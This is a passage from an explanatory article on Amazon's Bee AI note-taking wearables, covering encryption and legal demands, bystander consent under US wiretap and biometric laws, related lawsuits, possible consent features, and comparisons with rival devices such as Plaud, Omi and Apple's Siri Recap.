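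A more aggressive demand would require Amazon to change the software so that it copies one person's notes while the servers have her key. In 2016 the FBI made a similar demand of Apple, asking it to write software that would weaken the security of a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple refused, and the FBI got into the phone another way before the courts settled the question. Bee's transparency log would make such a change harder to hide, because phones should reject software that isn't listed. But if a judge ordered Amazon's separate team to approve the new version and say nothing, outsiders would see another fingerprint in the log and might not know what it was for.

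How well these protections work depends on the details of the encryption, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, has criticized the encryption on another Amazon product. In September 2026, Amazon's Ring introduced "Throw Away the Key Encryption", intended to reduce the amount of video available to Amazon and so potentially to the police. Portnoy and Klosowski (2026), writing for the EFF in *Cold TAKE*, said it might add "a speed bump" but fell well short of the privacy that people should demand from home cameras. Their criticism doesn't necessarily apply to Bee, which has a different design.

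In a divorce or a dispute at work, the other side's lawyers may bypass Amazon and ask the court to make the owner produce the notes. She can't refuse on the grounds that they are encrypted, because she has the key. Years of searchable notes on her conversations, including any mistakes in them, could be very useful to an opponent. Once a lawsuit is likely, she may also have a legal duty to keep notes she would rather delete.

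## Do the people being recorded get a say?

People being recorded get a say only through the Bee's owner. They can ask the owner to switch the device off or delete the conversation. Amazon hasn't described any way for them to refuse, read the notes or delete them without the owner's help. Federal law and most states let people record their own conversations without anyone else's consent. In California, Washington and roughly ten other states, doing so can be a crime.

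### A former Amazon engineer's objection

Jeff Williams, a former AWS security engineer who is now chief information security officer at the risk-intelligence company Sigma360, criticised the devices the day after the launch. *Amazon's new Bee AI devices have a bystander problem* (Bishop, 2026) reports his objection that the consent prompt and the indicator light reach the wearer, not the people the device records.

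In response, Amazon pointed to its safeguards, including the automatic shut-off and the reminders to ask permission. The shut-off does little for somebody who is talking, because it is triggered by silence, and the reminder goes to the owner. Neither alerts anyone else that Bee is on, so Williams's objection stands. Amazon could fairly reply that a phone's voice recorder doesn't alert them either, and that its maker also leaves it to the customer to ask permission.

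For phone calls, however, Apple has done more. Since late 2024, the iPhone's built-in call recorder has played an announcement that everyone on the line can hear. An Eclipse on the back of the same iPhone could take notes on the same call, but Amazon doesn't mention any announcement. The person at the other end can't see the light, so they depend on the owner to act on the prompt.

### One prompt, many people

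Amazon writes that Bee prompts its users to get permission from "call participants each time a recording is started". It says this applies to all Bee devices, so the Frontier should show the prompt too. It's unclear whether the prompt also appears for in-person conversations, because the wording says "each time" but mentions only "call participants". When an owner presses the button on a wristband, Bee has no obvious way to detect whether she is about to make a call or talk to someone in person, so the simplest design would show the prompt every time.

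Even then, one prompt can cover a lot of people. An owner might get her colleagues' agreement at a morning meeting, forget to switch Bee off, and still be in the same session when she has lunch with a friend. Amazon doesn't describe a second prompt when a new person joins.

The Frontier also has no screen, so the prompt presumably appears on the phone. One attraction of a wristband is that its owner can leave her phone in a bag, but then she may not see the prompt until the conversation is over.

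### Can a bystander see or delete the notes?

The privacy notice on Bee's website is Amazon's general customer notice, updated in June 2026. It treats using Amazon's services as consent, but someone who merely talked near a wristband hasn't used any. The notice lets people request access and deletion "to the extent required by applicable law", but this may not help a bystander much. If Bee's encryption works, Amazon's staff can't search the notes for her name, so they can't find her words to show her or delete them.

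It is up to the owner to delete a conversation in the app. Otherwise, Bee says the notes last 14 days on the free plan and indefinitely on Bee Pro. A bystander has no way to tell which plan the owner has.

Limitless, which makes a rival device called the Pendant, at least has a help page for people who are being recorded. The page, Liou's *Talking to Someone Wearing the Pendant*, explains what the device may capture, that a white light means it is recording, and that Limitless's terms require wearers to get consent. But Limitless also leaves deletion to the wearer and refers anyone with concerns to the person who recorded them.

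SiliconANGLE (2025) reported in July 2025 that Bee planned to record only people who had consented, but didn't appear to be doing so yet. Shibu adds that the consent would have been verbal. In *Wearing a device that listens to everything you say and hear*, Magid reports that Bee's co-founder Ethan Sutin told a newspaper columnist the company was working on a version that would ignore what other people said. Sutin said Bee was using their speech as context for summaries that were "all focused on things you've said".

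Amazon's October 2026 announcement mentions neither feature. Siegler says the Frontier listens to "everyone you interact with", and his worked out what his relatives wanted and needed. So Bee was evidently still using other people's speech then, and in his case for more than filling in context.

### Do people notice a small light?

BGR points out that the Pioneer's green light isn't immediately visible, especially on a wrist. A sleeve can hide it altogether. The Eclipse may be even harder to see in meetings, because it sits on the back of the phone and faces the table when the phone is lying face up.

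The best figures on whether people notice indicator lights come from laptops. For *Somebody's Watching Me?* (2015), Portnoff and colleagues switched on a webcam while people worked at a computer in a laboratory, and later asked whether they had noticed its light. On average, 45% noticed it during tasks on the computer, compared with 5% when they sat in front of the computer but worked on paper. Showing a symbol on the screen raised these figures to 93% for computer tasks and 59% for paper tasks.

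Those percentages don't apply directly to a wristband. People look at whoever they're talking to, and a light clipped to a collar could be easier to see than one above a laptop screen. But most participants missed a light right in front of them when their attention was elsewhere, and a dinner guest has less reason to look at the host's wrist.

A guest who notices the light may also misunderstand it. Fitness trackers often use green lights to measure the pulse, so a guest who saw a green light on a screenless wristband could easily assume it was measuring the wearer's pulse. For *Beyond LED Status Lights* (2018), Koelle and colleagues worked with design experts on alternatives for body-worn cameras because they suspected that ordinary status lights were too hard to notice and understand.

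People may also want more than a light to tell them they're being recorded. For a 2014 study, Denning and colleagues took a mock-up of camera glasses into cafés over 12 sessions and interviewed 31 bystanders. Most were indifferent or negative, and many were interested in being able to give permission or block the recording. The study was small, though, and people may mind cameras more than microphones.

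### One person's consent or everyone's?

The main federal law, the wiretap statute (18 U.S.C. § 2511), bans intercepting a conversation unless the person doing it is a party to the conversation or one party has agreed beforehand. This exception, known as the one-party rule, doesn't protect someone who captures a conversation in order to commit a crime or another legal wrong, such as blackmail. Violators can face up to five years in prison, and victims can sue for at least $10,000.

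States can be stricter, and Beside, which makes an AI phone assistant, lists 13 that require everyone's consent. Four are in the West (Washington, California, Nevada and Montana), two in the Midwest (Michigan and Illinois) and seven in the East (Florida, Maryland, Delaware, Pennsylvania, Connecticut, Massachusetts and New Hampshire). Shibu counts 11, as does *Recording laws and consent*, a guide from Hedy, another maker of AI note-taking software.

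The counts differ partly because some laws don't fit neatly into either group. Nevada's all-party rule applies to phone calls. Michigan courts have let participants record their own conversations, although the state's statute seems to require everyone's consent. Beside's list, which was written for phone calls, omits Oregon because one person's consent is enough to record a call there. But for most in-person conversations, Oregon requires the person recording to tell everyone, and a federal appeals court upheld that rule in January 2025. The list could therefore mislead Frontier owners in Oregon.

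In Washington, Amazon's home state, the owner can meet the consent requirement by announcing to everyone, in a reasonably effective way, that she is about to record. The announcement must also be recorded. The lawmakers who wrote this rule assumed there would be a tape, but Bee deletes the audio, so the owner's only record of the announcement would be a line in the transcript, if her plan includes transcripts.

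When a call crosses state lines, the law of the other person's state may apply. In 2006, California's supreme court applied the state's law to a company in Georgia that had recorded calls with Californians. An Eclipse owner in New York who calls her brother in Los Angeles should therefore ask his permission to record, and Beside gives the same advice to anyone who isn't sure where the other person is.

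### Is it recording if no audio remains?

Amazon says it never stores Bee's audio, which might seem to put the devices outside laws on recording. Much depends on the verbs in each statute:

| Law | What it restricts | Does it require stored audio? |
|---|---|---|
| Federal wiretap law | Acquiring the contents of a conversation with a device | No |
| California Penal Code § 632 | Eavesdropping on or recording a confidential conversation with an amplifying or recording device | Unsettled for live transcription |
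| Washington's privacy law | Intercepting or recording a private conversation with a device designed to record or transmit it | Probably not, since Bee transmits speech |
| New York's eavesdropping law | Overhearing or recording a conversation with a device, without any party's consent, by someone who isn't present | No |

Hedy says most consent laws apply to capturing or listening in on a conversation, even if no one keeps a file. Hedy is a vendor, but this reading goes against its own interest, because the opposite one would let it tell customers they don't need to ask for consent.

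California is the hardest case. Amazon could argue that Bee is more like a person taking shorthand than a tape recorder, and that a device that keeps no sound isn't a "recording device". A bystander's lawyer would reply that a transcript is a record, and that software has to hold the sound at least briefly to produce it. The lawyer could also quote Amazon's sentence about the consent prompt, which refers to each time "a recording is started", and the Pioneer page, where Bee tells customers when the device "stops recording".

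Amazon's cloud business, AWS, already treats transcription as something that can require consent. Its *Electronic Communication Notice and Consent Terms*, updated in March 2026, require hospitals and clinics that use Amazon Connect Health to tell people that the service may acquire, monitor, record, transcribe or otherwise process their words, and to get any consent the law requires. The terms cite both federal and California law. They would make it awkward for Amazon to argue that transcription alone never raises the issue of consent, but they don't prove that Bee needs the same consent, because companies write contracts cautiously.

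A less familiar federal rule may cover strangers' conversations. *Prohibition Against Eavesdropping*, a notice from Wildlife Acoustics, which makes recorders for animal sounds, quotes a Federal Communications Commission rule that bans using low-power radio devices for "overhearing or recording the private conversations of others" unless all parties authorise it. Such devices normally include Bluetooth gadgets. Talk at the next table is a conversation "of others", though an owner's chat with a friend arguably isn't. The rule applies only if overhearing is the purpose, so it would exclude most accidental recordings.

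### Dinner in New York and in Los Angeles

Dana is having dinner with her friend Luis. She started her Frontier as she arrived and hasn't mentioned it. Luis tells her he is getting divorced. At the next table, about a metre away, a woman tells a colleague that their company is going to lay off his whole team.

In New York, Dana can legally record her conversation with Luis because her own consent is enough under federal and state recording laws. Even if Luis objects when he finds out, he has no claim under these laws unless Dana had a criminal or similarly wrongful purpose.

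One-party consent doesn't cover the two colleagues at the next table, because Dana isn't part of their conversation and neither of them agreed to be recorded. Her better defences are that she didn't intend to record them and that they were talking where others could hear. Federal law protects spoken words only if the speaker reasonably expects that nobody is intercepting them. New York's offence applies to someone "not present" at the conversation, and Dana could argue that she was present for anything she could hear unaided. That argument is weaker if her microphones picked up words she couldn't hear.

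In Los Angeles, Luis's position is much stronger. California requires everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation, and since 2002 the test for confidentiality has been whether a speaker could reasonably expect that nobody was overhearing or recording. A quiet talk about a divorce in a corner booth would probably be confidential, but one shouted across a packed bar might not be. If the conversation is confidential and transcription counts as recording, Dana risks a fine of up to $2,500 and up to a year in jail. Luis could also sue her for $5,000 without showing that the notes harmed him.

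The same test applies to the two colleagues at the next table. If they are whispering, their conversation may be confidential, but Dana's microphones are less likely to pick it up. If they are talking loudly enough for the whole room to hear, the microphones are more likely to pick them up, but their conversation probably isn't confidential, so the law gives them less protection.

Intent matters in California too. In 1969 its supreme court held that a person who records a confidential conversation breaks this law if she wanted to record one or was substantially certain that she would. Accidentally recording one conversation at dinner probably doesn't meet that standard. Someone who keeps a Frontier on all day, every day, would find it harder to argue that she didn't expect to record a confidential conversation.

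Dana can solve most of this by saying, before they order, "My wristband takes notes. Is that all right?" If Luis agrees, she can legally record his words in both cities. She can hardly ask everyone at the other tables, so their privacy depends on the noise filtering. Amazon says the filtering works in a crowded restaurant. If it does, it protects strangers as well as improving the notes, but nobody seems to have tested how much of the next table's conversation still gets recorded.

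### Illinois and voiceprints

If Dana and Luis had met in Chicago, the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 might also apply. It covers voiceprints, which are measurements of a voice that can identify a person. A company must explain in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a written release. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation, or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. In 2024 the legislature limited these damages by counting repeated scans of the same person by the same method as one violation.

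Bee makes a reference sample of its owner's voice during setup, when Amazon can easily ask for a release. For everyone else, the law's relevance depends on whether Bee keeps the numbers that speaker separation uses to tell voices apart. If Bee discards them when the conversation ends, it can still tell "speaker 1" from "speaker 2" without knowing who they are, and a court might decide that the numbers aren't voiceprints. If Bee keeps them to recognise Luis next week, they look much more like what the law describes.

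Amazon hasn't said whether Bee recognizes other people by their voices. Siegler's Frontier named his relatives, but it could have identified them from the words alone. BGR found that an earlier Bee privacy notice listed "voice patterns" among its data, but that might have meant only the owner's.

AWS's *Biometric Notice and Consent Terms* mention the Illinois law in connection with two of its services that recognise voices, so the company knows about the issue. The businesses that use such services can give people a consent form, but Dana is unlikely to do that with the other people at dinner.

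A lawsuit against Fireflies.ai, a note-taker for online meetings, could help settle whether speaker labels count as voiceprints. In December 2025 an Illinois woman sued the company, alleging that it had made a voiceprint of her in a meeting although she had no account and had signed nothing. If the labels do count, Amazon would have reason to worry about labeling speakers in face-to-face conversations, such as those at a dinner.

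### The Otter.ai case

The most prominent wiretap case against an AI note-taker involves Otter.ai, whose software joins online meetings and transcribes them. Justin Brewer, who had no Otter account, sued in a federal court in California in August 2025, and his case became part of *In re Otter.AI Privacy Litigation*. According to the law firm MoFo, the plaintiffs say Otter captured their voices, stored the recordings and used them to train its AI with only the account holder's consent. They are suing under federal and California wiretap law.

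These were still allegations in February 2026, and MoFo said lawyers were only starting to test such claims. The law remained unsettled in June, when another law firm, Mayer Brown, published *AI Notetakers* (2026), whose title includes the phrase "Emerging Legal Risk".

Amazon is in a better position than Otter on two of the main allegations. It says it doesn't store Bee's audio, and Bee promised on its Pioneer page not to train AI models on customers' data. But Amazon's general privacy notice allows the company to use personal information to develop generative AI, so bystanders would benefit if Amazon repeated Bee's promise for the new devices. The third allegation, that only the account holder agreed, could apply to Bee almost unchanged.

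In February 2025, a federal judge in California let a case continue against Google over its call-centre AI. Callers to several companies had complained that the AI was analysing their calls. The judge reasoned that Google would count as an outsider listening in if it was capable of using the calls for its own purposes, even if it had not done so.

If other courts follow that approach, Amazon could use Bee's encryption as a legal defence, arguing that it can't use conversations it can't read. The flaws that auditors reportedly found in 2026 would weaken that argument, as would an owner's decision to let Amazon.com base shopping suggestions on their conversations. This defence would mainly help Amazon, because a Los Angeles owner who secretly records a friend can break the law even if no company is involved.

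### Offices, clinics and classrooms

Mayer Brown notes that outside participants can start these tools in work meetings without the organisation having any control over them, and that many companies have adopted the tools faster than they have written policies. A note-taking program often appears in an online meeting's list of participants, but a Frontier on a supplier's wrist isn't listed anywhere, so the company has to ask whether anyone is using one.

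UC Davis' *Recording Meetings* is one model for such a policy. Hosts have to get permission, tell people in advance how they will use the recording, and give them the chance to mute themselves and turn off their video. The university also warns that recordings of staff meetings can become public records. People meeting in person can't mute themselves, so the equivalent for a Bee would be to switch it off while someone who objects is speaking.

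US labour law complicates a complete ban, because employees can sometimes record at work to document their conditions. However, secretly recording contract talks between a union and an employer has become riskier. In June 2025 the acting general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board, who prosecutes cases under that law but does not decide them, took the position that such recording is always a violation.

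Dr. Jayne (2025), in the health technology column *Curbside Consult with Dr. Jayne 7/28/25*, noted that the Pioneer captures the conversations of people around the wearer and that its app asks for access to email, contacts, photos and location. If a nurse wore such a device, it would collect patients' names and diagnoses all day. HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, generally requires a clinic to have a contract with any company that handles this information for it, and Amazon doesn't mention one for Bee.

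HIPAA doesn't stop a patient from using a Bee at her own appointment, where notes on doses and follow-ups could be very useful. State recording law still applies, but the doctor will probably agree if she asks. She should leave it off in the waiting room.

In August 2025, Illinois passed a law that bars therapists from using AI on a session they record or transcribe unless the client has been told in writing and has agreed. Because the law covers transcription separately, it applies even if no audio is stored. In November, a patient sued Sharp HealthCare in San Diego, alleging that a doctor had used an AI note-taker without asking him and that his medical record falsely stated that he had consented. If he is right, the software recorded consent he never gave, and the language model that writes Bee's summaries could make the same mistake.

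California's education code bans anyone, including pupils, from using an electronic listening or recording device in a primary or secondary classroom without the consent of both the teacher and the principal. Because the ban includes listening devices, it covers a Bee whether or not the device stores audio. Colleges have more freedom to set their own rules, but federal disability regulations stop them from banning recorders in a way that excludes students who need a recorder because of a disability.

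Bee's app is for adults, but the device can also record children near the wearer. A parent can usually decide for her own child, but the parents of a seven-year-old who comes over to play may not know about the wristband. Amazon says it doesn't knowingly collect personal information from children under 13 without a parent's consent. If its encryption works, Amazon won't know that a child has been recorded, even when a summary includes the child's name and age.

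The Federal Trade Commission recently added voiceprints to the information its children's privacy rule protects, and companies had until April 2026 to comply. But the rule applies to online services that are aimed at children or whose operators know they are collecting a child's data, so it may not cover an adult's notes about a play date.

### The case for letting people use it

People have always repeated what their friends told them, and many write it down. Nobody asks permission before writing "Luis, divorce, call him Sunday" in a diary. Almost every adult also carries a phone that can record a whole dinner from inside a pocket and keep the audio. A device that shows a light and deletes the audio is an improvement on that, and is less useful for spying on a friend.

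The argument works best for an owner who turns Bee on for one conversation. It is weaker for all-day use, because a diary holds only what its writer chose to record, while Bee captures everything it hears and makes it searchable. A friend can also stop talking when they see someone taking notes, but they may not notice that Bee is on.

Some owners need the help more than others. Sutin told Magid that several people had written to Bee about how it helped them, including some who had had a stroke. Bee's home page quotes a customer with a hearing impairment who calls the device "one of the most helpful tools in my daily life", and another with ADHD who says it has cured their forgetfulness. The company chose these reviews, so they don't show how many people benefit, but a transcript may allow someone who can't follow a conversation in a noisy room to take part.

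A strict rule about asking permission to record would burden these owners more than others. A woman recovering from a stroke might have to explain her memory problems to every cashier. She could say "I use this to take notes" without giving a reason, but some people will ask for one. It seems fair to expect less formality for recording a pharmacy pickup than for recording an hour in a colleague's office.

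### What would give bystanders more control?

The simplest fix is for the owner to ask. Magic Notes' *Talking to clients/service users*, guidance for professionals who use an AI note-taker with their clients, suggests the wording "Is it okay if I record our conversation?" For meetings, Bloomberg Government's *AI Notetaking Poses Wiretapping, Discovery, and Ethical Pitfalls* proposes asking each person in turn, with a procedure for people who arrive late, object or change their minds. That is too much for coffee with a friend, but anyone who joins late would still need to be asked.

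Amazon could help by having the phone announce the recording when a session starts. The owner might find this embarrassing and could turn the volume down. On calls, the announcement would make the Eclipse more like Apple's recorder, if the other person could hear it.

Recording only enrolled voices would not fully solve the problem, because Bee has to listen to a voice and measure it before it can ignore it. It would also make mistakes. If it wrongly accepted 2% of what strangers said, it would keep 200 of every 10,000 words they spoke near the owner. To recognise Luis as someone who has agreed, Bee would have to store a sample of his voice, which the Illinois law regulates.

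Whether a consent feature is on by default matters as much as the feature itself. Limitless built a "consent mode" for new voices into its Pendant but reportedly left it off by default. In Santa Clara University's *This Always-Recording AI Microphone Will Make Your Coworkers Hate You*, the internet ethicist Irina Raicu calls this "a troubling signal about respect for privacy".

A mode that keeps only the owner's words would need no voice samples from anyone else. Dana's notes would include her promise to call on Sunday, but not Luis's account of the divorce. She would lose a lot, including the title of the book he recommended if she didn't repeat it aloud. Her own words could still reveal the divorce if she said, "I'm so sorry about you and Elena."

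Another proposal is for Bee to send a signal to nearby phones, which could then warn their owners. Since 2024, iPhones and Android phones have been able to give a similar warning when an unknown Bluetooth tracker, such as Apple's AirTag, seems to be travelling with someone. A tracker has to follow someone for a while before the phone warns them, but a microphone warning would have to appear at once. A commuter on a full train might therefore get several warnings about devices that can't pick up her voice. Warnings would also miss young children and anyone without a phone, and the signal would reveal to strangers that a person with hearing loss was using an aid.

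Letting people reply with a refusal would be harder still. Bee could detect a refusal from a nearby phone, but it couldn't tell which voice belonged to the phone's owner. The safe response would be to stop listening altogether, which would let any stranger in a café switch off everyone's notes.

A more practical change would use Bee's existing ability to tell speakers apart. When a new voice joins a session and keeps talking for a minute or so, the wristband could pause until the owner pressed the button again. It could also vibrate to alert her, if Amazon added a motor. She could still resume without asking the new person, and Bee would already have picked up that first minute, which it should then delete. But the reminder would come while the person was there to ask. The app could also offer to delete everything one speaker had said, so the owner could honor a refusal without losing the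 rest of the conversation.

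## How does Bee compare with other AI conversation recorders?

The Frontier is one of the cheapest wearable AI note-takers, and unlike most dedicated recorders, it keeps no audio. But Bee is a minor brand in this market. Plaud, a San Francisco company that appears to lead the market, counts three million users and lets them play back recordings. Apple is testing a similar feature on its newest watches, and many people can get decent meeting notes from software on a phone or laptop they already own.

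### Plaud's card and the Eclipse

Plaud's Note Pro is the obvious alternative to the Eclipse. It is a flat recorder about the size of a credit card that attaches magnetically to the back of a phone, and it has a small screen that shows its status and battery level. According to Notebookcheck, it cost $179 at its launch in 2025 and is 2.99 mm thick, about a third less than the 4.6 mm reported for the Eclipse.

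A long press starts a recording on a Plaud recorder. According to Plaud's *Key innovations overview*, a short press during the conversation marks that moment as important, so the summary should give it more weight. Owners can also add typed notes and photos. For example, a student could photograph a diagram the lecturer points to, which a Bee can't capture.

The Note Pro has four ordinary microphones and a fifth sensor that picks up vibrations. Pressed against a phone, this kind of sensor can detect the other person's voice from the vibrations of the earpiece, so the owner doesn't need to use loudspeaker. This doesn't work with earbuds, because the voice doesn't come out of the phone. Amazon hasn't mentioned a vibration sensor in the Eclipse, so the biggest unknown is how well it hears the other half of a call.

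Outsiders have also tested the Note Pro, but the Eclipse isn't on sale yet. *Plaud Note Pro*, a write-up from the German university TU Dresden, confirms Plaud's claims of a five-metre range and long battery life. The testers first had to reset the device because it showed an empty battery after an hour on the charger.

The main difference is that Bee deletes its audio, while Plaud keeps recordings as well as transcripts and summaries, with unlimited cloud storage. The Plaud device also has 64 GB of storage, so it can record with no phone nearby. With a Plaud, Leila could have replayed her brother's offer to ring the pharmacy. But keeping the recording would carry the risks that Bee avoids, and Sam would have to trust Plaud with a recording of his voice.

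Which one costs less depends on how much the owner records. Plaud's free plan covers 300 minutes of transcription a month. Someone who records an hour-long meeting every week would use about 260 minutes, so they could pay only $179. Two years with an Eclipse and the yearly Bee Pro plan would cost $299.97. The free Bee plan is cheaper still, but its summaries last only 14 days.

For all-day use, Bee is far cheaper. Bee's engineer Steve Korshakov estimated a volume of speech that works out at roughly 4,200 minutes a month. Plaud's $99.99 yearly plan stops at 1,200 minutes, so a heavy user needs the $239.99 plan:

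Plaud Note Pro, first year: $179 + $239.99 = $418.99

Bee Eclipse, first year: $99.99 + $99.99 = $199.98

### Pins, pendants and the Frontier

Plaud also makes the NotePin S, a capsule that can be worn on clothing. It is Plaud's closest product to the Frontier, and both have two microphones. Plaud describes the NotePin S as a recorder for in-person conversations and lists it with a range of three metres and a European price of €179, more than twice that of the Frontier.

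Omi, an $89 pendant, is closer to the Frontier in price and purpose. It listens through the day and turns conversations into summaries and tasks. *With Bee Acquisition, Amazon Makes a Big Play in AI Wearables* (Michelson, July 2025) grouped it with Bee among devices that cost little up front and then charge $10 to $20 a month. Omi's software is open source, so programmers can read it, change it or run parts of it on their own computers. Bee's customers have to rely on auditors to inspect its software. Omi suits people who enjoy tinkering with software, though most buyers probably don't.

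Friend, a $129 pendant with no subscription, also listens all day, but its purpose is to send its owner text messages, such as a joke about the film they're watching or encouragement before an interview. It doesn't suit people who want a reliable list of promises made in conversation. Its founder, Avi Schiffmann, spent more than $1 million on posters in the New York subway in 2025, and passers-by covered many of them with insults about AI. The company had sold only about 3,000 pendants by then.

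TechRadar's *Amazon's Bee AI assistant is now a wearable listening device* also compares Bee with the Pebble Index 01, a ring for quick voice notes. The ring records only while its wearer holds down a button. It can't summarise a meeting, but it mostly avoids the consent problem because the wearer is normally the only person talking into it.

Meta bought Limitless in December 2025, and Limitless immediately stopped selling its Pendant, which had launched at $99. It moved existing customers to its top plan for free, ended service in several places, including the European Union and the United Kingdom, and promised the remaining customers at least another year of support. That year is now up, so people who bought a Pendant to keep a long record of their lives have no guarantee that the service will continue.

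These are the closest rivals. Prices for Omi and Friend date from 2025.

| Device | Price | Subscription | Keeps audio? | How it starts | Battery life claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bee Frontier | $74.99 | Optional, $11.99 a month | No | Button | Up to 7 days |
| Bee Eclipse | $99.99, not yet on sale | Optional, $11.99 a month | No | Button | Up to 21 days |
| Plaud Note Pro | $179 at launch | Free for 300 minutes a month, then $99.99 or $239.99 a year | Yes | Long press | 30 to 50 hours of recording |
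| Plaud NotePin S | €179 in Europe | Same as Note Pro | Yes | Button | About 20 hours of recording |
| Omi | $89 | Optional | Depends on settings | Listens once switched on | Claims have ranged from half a day to three days |
| Friend | $129 | None | No, according to the company | Listens all the time | About 15 hours |
| Apple Watch with Siri Recap | From $399 | None announced | No | By hand or on a schedule | Depends on the watch |

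Plaud gives battery life in hours of continuous recording and Amazon gives it in days, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Someone who records four hours a day would have to charge a Note Pro about once a week, the same as a Frontier.

### Apple's more cautious version

Apple announced Siri Recap in September 2026 for the Apple Watch Series 12 and Ultra 4. The Next Web's *Apple's new watches listen, summarise and chime while they do it* lists starting prices of $399 and $799. Apple released a test version of Siri Recap to developers on 3 November, according to Six Colors' *Siri Recap and Live Rewind debut in watchOS beta* (2026).

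Apple describes a process like Bee's but one that discards much more. The watch encrypts the audio inside a sealed-off part of its chip and sends it to a similar part of the owner's iPhone. The phone transcribes the conversation there and condenses the transcript to less than half its length. Only this shorter text goes to Apple's servers, where a language model writes the summary. Apple says it can't read the text and that outside experts can check this. The owner never gets a transcript, and unsaved summaries can be set to disappear within seven days.

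Siri Recap also doesn't identify speakers. This avoids the mistake that put Sam's promise on Leila's list, but the summary might show only that someone will ring the pharmacy. Siri Recap leaves out some sensitive details, such as financial data. It also pauses when the owner is on a call through headphones, so it isn't an alternative to the Eclipse for many phone calls.

MacRumors' *Siri Recap Hands-On* (2026), based on two weeks with the test version, found that these safeguards limited Siri Recap's usefulness. This favours Bee, since Bee Pro subscribers get transcripts, speaker labels and years of searchable notes. However, the review is one tester's view of unfinished software.

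Siri Recap gives owners more control than Bee over when it runs. They can set it to run only at work, for example, or never at night. On its Pioneer page, Bee promised an automatic pause in chosen places, but Amazon didn't list one at launch. For people nearby, though, Apple's feature has much the same weakness as Bee. The watch chimes for Live Rewind, which shows the last 15 seconds of speech as text, but Apple describes no such signal for Siri Recap and only asks owners to be considerate.

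Few people can use Siri Recap so far. It needs one of the two new watches and an iPhone 16 or later, works only in English, and isn't available in China or, initially, the European Union. Someone who already owns the right watch and phone has little reason to buy a Frontier before trying Siri Recap. For someone who only wants the summaries, a $74.99 Frontier makes more sense than a $399 watch.

### Glasses, phones and meeting software

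Smart glasses have sold far better than listening pendants. Michelson, citing TechCrunch, put sales of Meta's Ray-Ban glasses at more than two million by July 2025. EssilorLuxottica, which makes them, later reported selling more than seven million pairs of smart glasses in 2025. People mostly buy them to take photos, listen to music and ask questions, but the glasses also have microphones close to the wearer's mouth. Meta has also bought Limitless, whose team knows how to turn a day of speech into notes. If Meta adds note-taking to the glasses, it could reach millions of people who didn't buy them to record conversations.

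Some phones can already record and transcribe speech. Google's Recorder app transcribes conversations on Pixel phones and labels the speakers at no extra cost, and iPhones can record and transcribe calls. The owner has to take out the phone and start the app, which is easy at a planned meeting but inconvenient when a conversation starts in a corridor. Other people are also more likely to notice a phone on the table than a wristband.

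A Bee is probably the wrong tool for online meetings. Software such as Otter, Fireflies and Granola gets the sound directly from the call or the computer, without room noise. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, considers such software Plaud's largest source of competition. Granola, like Bee, transcribes the meeting and doesn't keep the audio. A wristband is useful only when people are in the same room, or when the conversation starts before anyone thinks to open an app.

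Plaud's earbuds, the Plaud One, can record phone calls, online meetings and in-person conversations, Gizmodo reports. The owner can start recording from the earbuds, the case or the app. The case has its own mobile connection. Plaud claims 25 hours of recording from the case and six from the earbuds. They cost $249.99, and buyers need no AI subscription to get started, according to Android Authority. Plaud limited the first edition to 2,000 pairs and plans a wider release in 2027, HiConsumption reports, so for now they are more of an experiment than a rival to Bee.

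### Why did the Humane AI Pin and the Rabbit R1 fail?

The Humane AI Pin, released in April 2024, cost $699 plus $24 a month. It clipped to clothing, answered spoken questions and projected text onto the wearer's palm. Humane presented it as a way to leave the phone behind. Reviewers found it slow, hot and often wrong, and the projection was hard to read in daylight. The *New York Times* reported in June that Humane had received about 10,000 orders by early April, a tenth of what it had hoped to sell that year. In February 2025 HP bought most of the company's technology for $116 million, about half of what investors had put in. The pins stopped working ten days later, and most owners got no refund.

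The Rabbit R1, a small orange box with a screen and a scroll wheel, came out the same month at $199 with no subscription. Rabbit promised that its AI would operate other companies' apps for its owner, but at launch it worked with only four services, including Spotify and Uber, and not very reliably. A journalist soon got its software running on an ordinary Android phone, which made buyers wonder why they needed the device. Rabbit still sold more than 100,000 and released redesigned software in September 2025, but the R1 never became the new kind of computer the company had advertised.

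Bee's low price is an advantage over Humane. A year with Humane's pin cost nearly $1,000, while a year with a Frontier and Bee Pro costs between $174.98 and $206.88, about as much as a Rabbit R1. The R1's price attracted buyers, but the device wasn't useful. Bee's low price may also attract buyers, but many may stop wearing the wristband by spring.

The second argument for Bee is that it requires little of its owner. T3's *Amazon is turning Bee's wearable into a proactive 'second brain'* describes a log of daily life that needs no manual taps, though the owner still has to switch Bee on, charge it, ask other people's permission and correct the notes. Even so, Bee requires much less than the Humane pin did. The pin had to beat a phone at tasks such as sending a message, and its owner noticed immediately when it failed. Bee works alongside the phone and takes notes on casual conversations,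 which most people don't otherwise do, so nobody is waiting if it's slow.

The same quality makes Bee's failures easier to overlook than the pin's. Bee doesn't try to replace the phone, which was the mistake that hurt Humane most, but it is not yet clear that its notes are worth the trouble of wearing it.

Bee's dependence on its maker's servers is a weakness it shares with both gadgets and the Limitless Pendant. Amazon has far more money than Humane had, but it dropped its Halo line of wearables in 2023. Owners can guard against losing their notes by exporting them from time to time.

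### Who is selling the most?

Amazon doesn't appear to have published sales figures for Bee. The only public number is the startup's 2025 claim that "thousands" of people used the Pioneer every day.

Much more information is available about Plaud, though nearly all of it comes from the company. In October 2026, Plaud announced that it had passed three million users since 2023, as CoRRiENTE's *AI音声デバイス「Plaud」世界累計ユーザー数が300万人を突破* (2026) reported from a press event in Tokyo. This total is cumulative, so it presumably includes people who have stopped using their recorders.

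Subscription revenue is better evidence that people find the notes useful. In June 2026, Plaud announced $100 million in annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its current subscriptions. At $100 to $240 per subscriber, that would be about 420,000 to one million paying customers, or between a fifth and a half of the roughly two million users Plaud claimed at the time. Even the lower figure suggests that many people will keep paying for notes on their conversations, at least when they use them for work.

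Sacra's *$250M/year Granola for plumbers* estimates that Plaud's revenue was $250 million a year in September 2025, split about evenly between devices and subscriptions. That would put subscription revenue at about $125 million a year, more than Plaud itself reported nine months later. One of the figures may be too high, or Sacra and Plaud may define a subscription differently. Sacra also estimates that Pocket, a newer maker of AI recorders, was taking in $27 million a year by February 2026, five months after its launch.

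Halfway through 2026, Plaud forecast $500 million in sales for the year, according to *Forget basic transcriptions* (Siddiqui, 2026). Even if Plaud falls well short, its results are evidence of a market for AI hardware, despite the Humane pin's failure.
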